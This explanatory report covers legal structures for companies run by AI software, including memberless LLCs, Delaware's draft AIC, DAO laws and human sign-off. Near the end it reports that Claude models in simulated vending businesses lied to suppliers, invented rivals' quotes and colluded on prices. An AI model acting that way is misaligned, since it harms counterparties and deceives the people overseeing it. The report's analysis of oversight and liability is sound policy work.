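New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company without members stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the section on dissolution clearly allows for periods without members. If the definition does not rule out 180 days without members, it does not show how long a company can go without them.

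Scherer also argues that the uniform act requires every LLC to have either members or managers in charge. Bayern answers that the act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so an LLC can be classed as member-managed even if it has no members.

Scherer also notes that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", and takes this as a sign that the legislature expected humans to have ultimate control. Similar wording counted against Thaler in the American patent case, but it is much weaker evidence here, because companies have managed LLCs in New York for decades despite the pronouns.

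Bayern has the stronger arguments about wording. Scherer's broader objection is that an LLC run by software forever would be absurd, and that judges do not read statutes to produce absurd results. Bayern responds that memberless companies are already familiar, since Virginia, North Carolina and the uniform act allow lawyers to form "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until a client needs the company. But, as Bayern acknowledges, a shelf company is meant to get an owner, and a judge could accept a temporary lack of members while rejecting a permanent one. Delaware judges would have some room to make that distinction because section 18-1104 of the Delaware Code applies the general rules of law and equity to cases that the LLC statute does not cover.

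Bayern's more practical reply is that a court would consider the question only in a concrete dispute. Suppose a robot uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot is behind the company and sue. Bayern asks what the court would do with the house if it declared the company dissolved. Returning it to the seller, who has already been paid, would be a windfall, and the neighbours have suffered no obvious legal wrong.

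A court could order a sale instead. Delaware's statute would then require the company to pay its creditors and give the rest to its members, unless the agreement named somebody else. This company has no members, so the judge would have to decide who gets the rest. Many of the people likely to sue would not want the company declared invalid. A roofer with an unpaid bill, for instance, needs the LLC to exist in order to collect.

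### Members who cannot interfere

Bayern thinks the result would hold even if this argument failed, because a founder can give a company members who have no practical way to interfere. The founder could form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Each company would always have a member, but the software would make that member's decisions too. Delaware stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

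Alternatively, the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, under an agreement that lets them overrule the software only if 990 of them agree. If the founder also paid 20 of them to vote against every proposal, at most 980 could vote in favour. A simpler version has four members who support the project and agree that only a unanimous vote can change it.

These arrangements are most vulnerable to a lawsuit by a member, a risk that a memberless company doesn't face. Under the uniform act, any member can ask a court to dissolve an LLC if its business is unlawful, if it can no longer operate as agreed, or if those in control have acted fraudulently, and the LLC's agreement cannot remove those grounds. One of the 1,000 strangers could therefore take the company to court even after the other 999 had lost interest. Delaware lets members give up the right to seek dissolution,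 although in 2013 one of its judges left open whether they could do so in every circumstance.

A founder could also stay on as the sole member and do nothing. This arrangement is the easiest to set up but the least secure for the software, because a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time. Even Scherer, commenting on the practical side of Bayern's proposal, did not see "any provisions that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

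Dishonest founders have the simpler option of naming a member who does not exist. The state would probably not notice, since it does not normally see the operating agreement, and anyone who objected would have to discover the deception and prove it.

### Competition between states

A legislature could close these gaps by requiring every LLC to have a human manager. Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, is one of Bayern's opponents but accepts much of the legal analysis. LoPucki (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic Entities* that "The survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. LoPucki fears that companies controlled by software will hide that fact while they trade, accumulate wealth and do harm.

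LoPucki doubts that a ban by one state would work. American states compete for company registrations, which bring in fees, and a founder can register in a state without doing any business there. If Ohio required LLCs to have human managers, the founder could register elsewhere and still trade in Ohio under the internal affairs doctrine. An existing company could move its registration. Bayern, who sees this more favourably, also notes that one permissive state would be enough. LoPucki adds that governments do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones were breaking a ban. LoPucki also argues that algorithms can lawfully control most types of company, not only LLCs, in most countries.

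Competition has not removed every restriction, however. Delaware depends heavily on company registrations but still requires its corporations to have human directors. Perhaps too few businesses have wanted anything else, and demand for AI-run companies might change that. Congress could also impose a national rule, which would leave founders with only foreign registrations. LoPucki's point about hidden control is harder to answer, because a national ban would be as difficult to enforce as a state one if officials could not see who was making the decisions.

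*Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023), an essay in *Science*, started from similar legal premises but drew the opposite conclusion. Daniel Gervais is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay has since founded an AI company, Norm Ai. They opposed trying to ban powerful AI and proposed "wrapping" it in a legal form, which would give courts a defined target when something went wrong. They also wanted researchers to build legal rules into AI agents and train other AI systems to check compliance. In a newspaper version, they observed that some states let an LLC have no human owner, for example after all the partners have died, though legislators probably did not have AI in mind.

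Suing a company helps a victim only if the company has money. Suppose a memberless LLC's delivery drone injures a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the company, but it may have spent its money on drones, and it has no owner who might put in more. Bayern suggested in 2014 that states could require such companies to pay an annual fee, accept legal papers electronically and satisfy any judgments against them to keep operating.

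The cyclist might also sue the person who built the system. An LLC protects its members from the company's debts, but does not protect anyone from liability for their own carelessness. Bayern concluded that a selfish developer would gain little by setting up an LLC, and suggested that future statutes could encourage developers to use one by reducing their personal liability. That would make AI systems easier to sue but leave victims with fewer people to sue.

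Nay now uses the risk of migration as an argument for legislation. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Delaware's secretary of state, Patibanda-Sanchez, warned that AI-run businesses will move offshore if the United States does not give them a way to operate under supervision. Unlike Bayern's company, the form they proposed would have a member responsible for its funding.

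### Laws for organisations run by code

Some legislatures have passed laws that allow software a role in company management, mostly with blockchains in mind. A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) carries out its rules through programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Members typically vote with digital tokens. If they approve a payment, a program called a *smart contract* can make it without a treasurer. Reyes (2021) found in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states had changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through code. Vermont, for example, has since 2018 allowed an LLC to provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology.

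Wyoming went further in 2021 with a law that lets a DAO register as an LLC by stating in its founding document that it is a DAO. The original version let a DAO choose to be "member managed" or "algorithmically managed", meaning managed by the smart contract. It allowed the second option only if people could update the smart contract. MetaLeX's *Wyoming’s Legal DAO-saster*, a post about the bill, objected that the bill never defined algorithmic management and assumed that a DAO must be managed either by an algorithm or by its members.

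In 2022 Wyoming dropped the option of a DAO managed by software alone. The law now gives management to the members, or to the members together with smart contracts, and every smart contract the DAO uses must be updatable. Software can still do most of the work, but Wyoming's DAO law may give it less freedom to manage a company than Bayern finds in ordinary LLC law.

In 2024 Wyoming added another legal form for blockchain networks, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. It needs at least 100 members, which makes it a poor fit for an AI system acting alone, but companies can be members as well as people.

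The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that registers many foreign companies and ships, passed a law in 2022 that allows DAOs to register as LLCs. Like Wyoming's original law, it lets them choose to be managed by their members or by algorithms. Some of the people behind a DAO must still pass identity checks, so a program could not register one without human help.

Token voting is another way AI systems could gain control of a company, because a blockchain does not check whether a voter is human. *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, an internet forum post, considers what would happen if AI systems held most of a company's tokens and elected another AI system as its administrator. The smart contract would act on the votes, but they might not count in law. An AI system cannot legally own a token, so a court would probably look for the person or company behind each token, and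 that person or company might be hard to find.

### Courts and known practice

No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software. Bayern treated a legal challenge as hypothetical in 2019, and the arguments about definitions, deadlines and absurdity remain predictions of how a judge would rule.

Courts have ruled on DAOs, but not on any without humans. In June 2023 a federal court in California ruled against Ooki DAO, which the US derivatives regulator had sued over an illegal trading platform. The DAO had not registered as a company, and the court treated it as an association, meaning a group of people, that could be sued. It lost by default because it did not appear to defend itself. A memberless LLC run by an AI system could lose the same way if it had no lawyer.

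There is also little evidence that anyone has built Bayern's company. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic that has explored using a Wyoming DAO for this purpose, with an AI system either serving as the managing member or holding a membership interest. This was a legal exercise, not a trading business. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote in July 2026 that the question was "no longer hypothetical", but did not name a company that operates without humans.

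Such companies may exist even though no examples are known. A founder who had followed the four steps would have no duty to announce it, and the company's customers might never ask who was in charge. But a company that wanted a bank account would face identity checks, and most founders want to remain members so that they can keep the profits.

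## Bills in Delaware and Argentina for companies run by AI

Anyone who wants software to run an American company today must rely on laws written for human managers. Delaware officials have drafted a new company form, the *artificial intelligence company* (AIC), in which an AI agent is the manager and the owner must keep the company funded. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed companies that need no human owner or director.

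### Where the Delaware draft came from

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, according to Government Technology. She asked the commissioners whether the state should allow it. A legislative resolution gave the commission until January 2026 to draft a law, Delaware News reported. A subcommittee led by commissioner Patrick Callahan then worked on rules for a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which regulators relax some rules for a limited time, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025).

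The result is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at a Wilmington firm. Norm Ai, which John Nay runs, leads what Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez call a "public-private partnership" to develop the framework for working with industry. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, pointed out that the official who would run the trial and the founder of the firm building it were the ones presenting the plan.

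The state has a financial interest too. Taxes and fees on companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new kind of company would add to that revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. When the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X in April that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's project.

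*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that no legislator had introduced Delaware's draft bill by 19 November 2026. Spotlight Delaware expects a legislator to introduce it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### The owner, the manager and the human contact

An AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member. Under the chapter on AICs, the member could be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The chapter on the sandbox allows only organisations, so no human could own an AIC directly during the trial. One AIC could not be the member of another. An AIC that lost its member would have to dissolve, which rules out a memberless company like Bayern's.

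The member chooses an AI agent as manager. The draft counts this software as a "person" when it acts as manager and makes it the company's legal agent, contrary to the Restatement, which treats a program as only an instrument. The status is narrow, since the AIC, not the software, owns the property, makes the contracts and answers lawsuits. The manager must record its every action and can decide to pay profits to the member. The member can retrain or replace the software. If the AIC has no manager, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days.

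The member also designates a human, the *member representative*, to act for it. The company's registered agent (a local business that accepts legal papers) forwards lawsuits to this person. The draft does not require the representative to monitor the software or make them liable for what it does. If the member is an LLC, it could itself follow a program's decisions, under the kind of operating agreement Bayern proposes. The only human in the structure might then be a representative who just receives legal papers, although the officials who admit companies to the trial could refuse such an applicant.

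An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but it would have to publish a statement of purpose and stay within it. When asked whether an AIC might run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" but added that he did not think a company would do this in the real world.

The trial is narrower than most accounts suggest. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an "entity", a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to a restaurant but not to an individual customer. Quinn describes a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, where an AI agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set prices and hired staff since April. Such a shop already operates without any special law, but it could not sell to the public as an AIC.

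Before dealing with a business, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the draft limits that member's liability, that the state does not endorse the AIC, when the test will end, and how to complain. A business that then goes ahead accepts that only Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear a dispute over the deal.

### What the software knows and intends

Under *Meridian*, a court attributes a human's knowledge to a company. The draft instead presumes that the AI agent and the AIC both know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended whatever it did and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

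This would help in the Law Commission's example, where a system learns to deceive investors and no employee reads its messages. Investors suing an AIC would not need to find a human who knew that the statements were false. Criminal cases are less certain, because prosecutors normally have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt and a court might not accept a presumption in place of that proof.

The presumption about knowledge is very broad. Suppose an AIC sells a hotel two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed. A human manager who had forgotten reading about the reaction years earlier could honestly deny knowing about it. An AI agent trained on chemistry textbooks can probably work out the reaction, so the law would presume that the AIC knew, even if the agent never considered it.

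The draft is unclear about whether the company could rebut this presumption. It uses the word "presumed", which usually allows contrary evidence, but under another subsection the company "is deemed to know" the same facts, and that wording usually does not. Neither presumption applies to the member.

### When the member has to pay

The member must put in enough cash at the start to make the AIC *adequately capitalised*, meaning that it can continue in business, has enough capital for its work, and can pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The secretary of state sets the minimum, which is not specified in the draft.

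In general, the member does not owe the AIC's debts. The draft makes these exceptions and adds some separate duties to pay.

| Situation | Consequence for the member |
|---|---|
| The AIC was not adequately capitalised when it acted | A claimant may argue that the AIC was only the member's agent or instrument, but must still prove it |
| The member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law | Liable, even if the AIC had enough capital |
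| The member caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose | Liable, even if the AIC had enough capital |
| The AIC's capital falls short | Must pay in more, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this |
| The member took a payout knowing that it would leave the AIC short | Must repay the excess |
| The AIC has dissolved and given the member what was left | Can owe later claimants up to the amount received |

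The member also remains liable for its own wrongs under other laws. "Wilful" also covers a person who "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez mention fraud, wilful lawbreaking and failure to provide capital as limits on the member's protection, but omit the rule on the stated purpose.

Under the draft, the member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. Those duties look hard to enforce, because only the member may sue in the AIC's name. A receiver, whom the Court of Chancery can appoint to wind up an AIC, might be able to enforce them later.

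### A contract the AI agent cannot perform

Suppose Brindle AIC sells packaging. Its member is Brindle Holdings, an LLC owned by two investors. The secretary of state has set the minimum capital at $100,000, and the AIC has $180,000 in cash and no debts. Its AI agent agrees to deliver 200,000 jars to a jam company by August for $500,000. No factory can make the jars before October. The jam company buys them elsewhere for $800,000 and sues for the extra $300,000.

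The AIC is bound, because its manager is its agent and selling jars is within its stated purpose. The jam company wins and takes the $180,000, but is still $120,000 short.

The jam company could argue that the agent committed fraud by making a promise it knew it could not keep. The agent could have worked out that no factory had the capacity, so the draft presumes that it knew. This might strengthen the case against the AIC, which has no money left. To reach Holdings on this ground, the jam company would have to show that Holdings used the AIC to commit fraud. That would be difficult after one bad order, but easier if Holdings had seen the agent make similar promises before and left it running.

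The argument based on the duty to provide more capital is stronger. After the judgment, the AIC owes $300,000. To be adequately capitalised, it needs total assets of more than $400,000, which is the debt plus the minimum. Holdings would have to add more than $220,000. The jam company, as a creditor, could enforce this duty and would then collect everything it was owed.

If that reading is right, the member has almost no protection from the AIC's debts, because any large debt leaves the company short of capital and requires the member to contribute more. Holdings would point to the general rule that a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". It could add that the exception for an AIC that was short of capital when it acted would be nearly pointless if the member had to cover every later shortfall. Zeberkiewicz has described limited liability as the incentive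 for companies to join the trial, so he presumably did not mean to remove it. But the draft expressly gives creditors the power to enforce contributions, and a court would have to give that power some effect.

Holdings could also dissolve the AIC, which a member may do at any time, and argue that it no longer had to keep the AIC funded. The jam company would reply that Holdings already owed the money.

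Even if the jam company won on this point, it might recover little. An applicant must show adequate capital when it applies, but the draft does not require it to stay well funded. If Holdings has $5,000 left, the jam company gets $5,000 more, and ordinary LLC law protects the two investors. The draft also puts no duty on the AI model's developer. In the worst case, the jam company ends up roughly where it would have been with an ordinary LLC, though it would have received a warning and could examine the agent's records.

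### Stopping an AIC

As secretary of state, Patibanda-Sanchez or her successor would administer the trial, directly or through a designee, and chair the committee that admits companies and can choose which state rules to waive for each of them. The committee could not waive criminal or consumer protection laws, and an agency could refuse to let it waive a rule that the agency enforces. Six of the ten voting members would be appointees whom the governor or the secretary of state could dismiss at will, and six votes would be enough for a decision.

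The administrator can immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the participant is about to break the law, or if the participant's conduct is "contrary to public policy" or harmful to the state. The participant can appeal to the committee, which the secretary of state chairs. Creditors, the attorney general and the secretary of state can separately ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, for example because it lacks capital.

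The draft bars court appeals against the committee's decisions to admit, reject or expel a company. An AI agent can sign many contracts in the time it takes to arrange a hearing, which is a good reason to let an official act first but does not explain why a court could not review the decision a month later. The bar also affects outsiders, who could not use the usual procedure for challenging state agencies if the committee waived a rule that protected them. The chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or a designee, also votes on the committee, and that court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, where disputes over AIC contracts would go.

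An order to dissolve a company does not switch off its software, so the draft relies on the participant to do that. The participant must swear when it applies that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent, and must describe its emergency measures. The draft does not require anyone to test those measures, and it does not stop the owner from giving the same software the same work in an ordinary LLC.

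Records that applicants and participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The public could see an AIC's name, member and stated purpose, but not its testing plan or its reports of things going wrong. Officials could share the records with other regulators. The committee would have to publish a final report and could also publish interim ones.

That report could come too late for legislators deciding whether to renew the law. The trial lasts 30 months and must begin within six months of the bill's enactment, and the act expires after 36 months. The committee has up to six months after the last test ends to report. If the trial starts as late as allowed and a test runs to the end, the law will expire on the day the trial finishes. Legislators would then have to decide without the committee's findings, unless the committee reported early. Companies that joined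 more than six months into the trial would also have less than the 24 months the draft otherwise allows for a test.

### Congress takes an interest

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the plan. His committee's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced an investigation into the "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency" in Delaware's initiative. Comer asked for details of safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter, and no fuller reply had become public by early December.

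A letter cannot stop Delaware's legislature from passing a bill, but Congress could override state company law. The draft's rules on records firmly support Comer's complaint about transparency. His complaint about liability is harder to assess. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the protection for owners seemed too generous and lacked a well-developed justification. That criticism is fair if a member like Brindle Holdings can leave the jam company $120,000 short, but much less so if creditors can make the member cover the difference. The drafters could clarify this by adding one sentence before anyone introduces the bill.

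Supporters reply that AI agents are already doing business without such rules. Callahan cited Morgan Stanley, an investment bank that he said was giving AI agents access to its stock trading platforms, and argued that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong. That overstates the gap, because existing law generally binds a business to what its AI agents do. The AIC's additions to existing law are the required capital, the warnings and the activity records. A legislature could require these from businesses that use AI agents without limiting the owners' liability.

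### Splitting one business into many companies

Capital requirements are meant to make limited liability tolerable by ensuring that a company has some money when it harms someone. Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, argues that they may not work for AI companies (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). His argument starts from the fact that an owner can create AI companies at almost no cost, and so can divide one business among many of them.

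A delivery business with 40 robot vans and $4 million can pay in full if one van causes a $1 million accident. If the owner instead forms 40 companies, each with one van and $100,000, the total capital is the same, but the victim can collect only $100,000 from the company whose van was involved.

Splitting the business can also make the owner less careful. A $200,000 safety check that would certainly prevent the accident is worth buying for the single company, which would otherwise lose $1 million. The owner of the 40 companies would lose only $100,000, so the check is not worth buying. Zucca finds that companies with a few units each keep most of the protection, so the effect does not depend on splitting a business completely.

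Human owners have long split businesses into many companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had divided his business among ten corporations, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this did not by itself make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Each extra company needs someone to keep its accounts, answer its letters and file its reports, which AI software can do for a thousand companies almost as cheaply as for one. Software that controlled a company's money might also form the additional companies itself.

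Delaware's trial has some protection against this. A committee must approve every participant, and each proposed innovation needs its own application and fee, so 40 nearly identical requests would be noticeable. A flat minimum would also make splitting more expensive, since each of the 40 companies would have to meet it. But a minimum high enough to cover a $1 million accident would keep most small businesses out. The duty to provide more capital would not solve the problem either, because the owner could put a separate, nearly empty LLC above each AIC. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into Delaware's permanent law if the trial goes well, and the committee's scrutiny might then end.

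Zucca's second objection is that many AI companies will use the same model. Insurance works because accidents usually happen to different people at different times. If 500 purchasing companies run on a model that misreads a common delivery term, they may all order the wrong goods in the same week, and an insurer covering them would face 500 claims at once. The developer is best placed to prevent this but, according to Zucca, bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules.

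Zucca compares the developer to a bank that bundles its loans and sells them to investors, and so has less reason to check whether the borrowers can repay. Regulators make such banks keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all of the losses that companies using its model cannot pay. If outsiders could not observe its safety work, it would have to bear all the harm that its model's defects cause. He acknowledges that the 5 per cent rule has a different purpose, but his figure is far higher than what regulators now require of banks.

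Stricter ordinary capital rules would not be enough. Insurance regulators use a 99.5 per cent standard, which requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. A failure with a 1 in 500 chance falls outside that standard, so a company that cut the chance to 1 in 5,000 would still have to hold as much capital. Delaware's test has a similar weakness, because it checks whether an AIC is solvent and can pay its debts, which gives little indication of the risk of a rare failure that has not happened yet.

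Zucca would add together the liability of all companies under common control, make developers pay for defects in their models and hold capital for that purpose, and judge capital rules partly by the incentives they create. The Delaware draft does none of these things. Zucca does not conclude that AI companies should have no limited liability. His results come from economic theory and cannot yet be tested because no AICs exist, but the basic argument about splitting assumes only that companies are cheap to set up and that owners respond to cost. Adding liability together would be difficult in practice, since a court can do so only if it can find out who controls the companies.

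### Milei's company without owners

Milei set out his plan in an opinion article for the Financial Times. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, a summary on a small website, describes a "non-human corporation" run entirely by AI agents or robots, with no human shareholder, owner or director required. The summary contrasts this with the DAO laws of Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, which it says still assume that a human is involved somewhere. Bayern would dispute that ordinary LLCs need a human, but Milei's plan would explicitly allow companies without one.

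Under Delaware's draft, the owner has to supply capital, can replace the software and receives the profits. In a company without an owner, no one has a duty to add money after losses, and the company can keep growing when it earns money because no shareholder is asking for dividends. The founder may also have no right to change the software if it starts doing something the founder never intended.

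Supporters could answer that a foundation also has no owners, yet can hold large sums and operate for centuries. But a foundation has human trustees with legal duties, and a court can replace them. The equivalent power over an ownerless AI company would be to replace its software, and an official would have to decide what the company was for in order to use it.

Requiring a human legal representative could make a company run by AI easier to hold responsible. The representative could accept lawsuits and sign documents that need a human signature, so the company would not lose by default as Ooki DAO did. Victims could collect from the representative only if that person was also liable, and few people would accept personal liability for software they could not control.

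The other requirement is unlimited liability for the promoter, the person who sets the company up. This would protect victims better than Delaware's draft does, if the promoter was solvent and within reach of the courts. It would also answer Zucca's first objection, because a promoter who owed the debts of all 40 delivery companies would gain nothing by splitting the business. But it would remove the main reason for forming a company. A promoter who was liable for everything but held no shares, and so had no claim to the profits, would be worse off than a sole trader running the same software. Most founders would therefore want to own the company after all, or would look for someone with no money to act as promoter.

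## Human office-holders who approve what AI decides

An ordinary company can let software run its business by keeping a human director and leaving the decisions to the software, as the garden shop with the AI pricing system does. To keep the human's role from becoming a formality, some laws and companies require *human sign-off*, meaning that a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. How useful sign-off is depends on what that person does before signing.

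### What Luna decides

The AI agent Luna makes the decisions at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, but does not hold the legal responsibility. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, developed Luna. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the startup's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card, a phone line, internet access and the security camera feeds, and told it to make a profit.

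Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna has authority over stock, prices, hiring, opening hours and supplier contracts. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved first. Luna consults "the Board", apparently the people at Andon Labs, when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. An AI system's description of its own work is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the reporter's account.

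| Matter | Who decides | Who is responsible in law |
|---|---|---|
| The lease | The founders, before Luna started | Andon Labs |
| Stock, prices and opening hours | Luna, mostly without prior approval | Andon Labs, as buyer and seller |
| Hiring | Luna, after phone interviews | Andon Labs, as employer |
| Dismissal | Luna recommended it, and people at Andon Labs approved it | Andon Labs, as employer |

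The shop's permits must also belong to a legal person, so Luna cannot hold those either.

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI store manager, had dismissed an employee, which it believed was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's staff handbook called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna had lost track of the handbook and kept forgiving the lateness. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and then consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

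Andon Labs raised the subject, chose when to do so and asked a leading question, so the dismissal is poor evidence that an AI system can make such a decision alone. The company replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have agreed with Luna, but this does not show they would have raised the matter themselves. An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor.

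Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Petersson nonetheless describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs, which does gain from headlines about AI bosses. But Luna does seem to make the routine decisions, including the bad ones. In its first weeks it struggled with staff schedules and kept ordering candles, and by August the shop had made sales but no profit.

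Andon Labs could step in because it studies everything Luna does. The owner of 300 such shops would probably look mainly at the accounts, and could miss much of what the AI did. In the company's simulated vending businesses, Claude models lied to suppliers, invented rivals' quotes and coordinated prices with competing agents far more often than other leading models did, according to Sources. A director who saw only the monthly profit might have been pleased with the results and unaware of this conduct.

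Andon Labs employs the staff itself so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgment alone, but it does not expect its safeguards to last. Its launch announcement, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, predicted that "humans will not be able to stay in the loop" as such businesses develop.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

A human can sign off on a decision with little review, as happened at the American health insurer Cigna. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer refuses it for medical reasons. Cigna used a program called PxDx, which compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments. The program approved payment if they matched and otherwise added the claim to a batch for a doctor to refuse. PxDx was much simpler than today's AI systems, but the doctors approved its output in the way a human might approve an AI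 system's.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors did not have to open the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deal with 50 claims: "We literally click and submit", according to *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's Payer Issues).

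In early 2022 Cigna's dashboards set a target of four minutes for a different task, reviewing requests to approve treatment in advance (prior authorisation), according to a ProPublica article that the doctors' group PNHP republished. At that pace, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for ten doctors. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do a good job in four minutes.

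Cigna argued that PxDx pays providers quickly and leaves its doctors more time for complex cases. It added that a refusal should not cost patients extra if they use providers in Cigna's network. In an interview that OPB broadcast, the reporter Maya Miller accepted that the program approves some claims automatically, but pointed to the size of the batch it refused. Cigna's argument is reasonable for approvals, since few people object when an insurer pays too easily, but weaker for refusals, because a patient may need a test for a reason that the diagnosis code does not show.

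Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House committee that handles health insurance, wrote to Cigna asking about PxDx. ProPublica reported that she cited figures showing that about 80 per cent of certain prior authorisation denials were overturned, and suggested that many PxDx refusals might be wrong too. The comparison is rough, because prior authorisation is a different process and the figure may cover only appealed refusals.

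Patients also sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let some of their claims proceed, partly because their insurance plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Since January 2025, California has also allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and only after considering the patient's own medical history.

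### When the AI system is wrong

Cigna's doctors had little reason to slow down. Researchers have also tested people who were trying to get the answer right.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, published three experiments in January 2026 with 1,372 participants. The participants answered reasoning puzzles, many of which have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to answer some puzzles wrongly. When it was wrong, participants accepted its answer about 73 per cent of the time and overruled it about 20 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, a correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and a faulty one lowered it by 15. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but faulty advice still lowered it.

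Wrong advice from AI can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT available. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

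The effort of disagreeing also matters. In a 2025 experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. The difference in effort was much larger for Cigna's doctors, who could agree with PxDx on 50 claims with one click but had to open a file to disagree.

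These experiments may make human reviewers look better or worse than they are at work. Researchers plant many errors so that they have something to measure, but a good AI system makes few, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare events. On the other hand, a tax inspector or loan officer knows the job far better than most volunteers know reasoning puzzles, and may face a complaint or lawsuit after a bad decision.

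### Nominee directors

Long before AI, lawyers dealt with people who hold a post but follow someone else's instructions. A *nominee* director sits on a board while another person decides how they vote. Some nominees do a real job, such as an employee whom an investment fund places on the board of a company it has invested in. Others sell little more than the use of their names. A review of financial regulation in the Channel Islands, published by the British government in 1998, estimated that the 575 or so residents of Sark held about 15,000 directorships, and that three of them held between 1,600 and 3,000 each. Someone with 3,000 directorships who worked 2,000 hours a year would have 40 minutes for each company.

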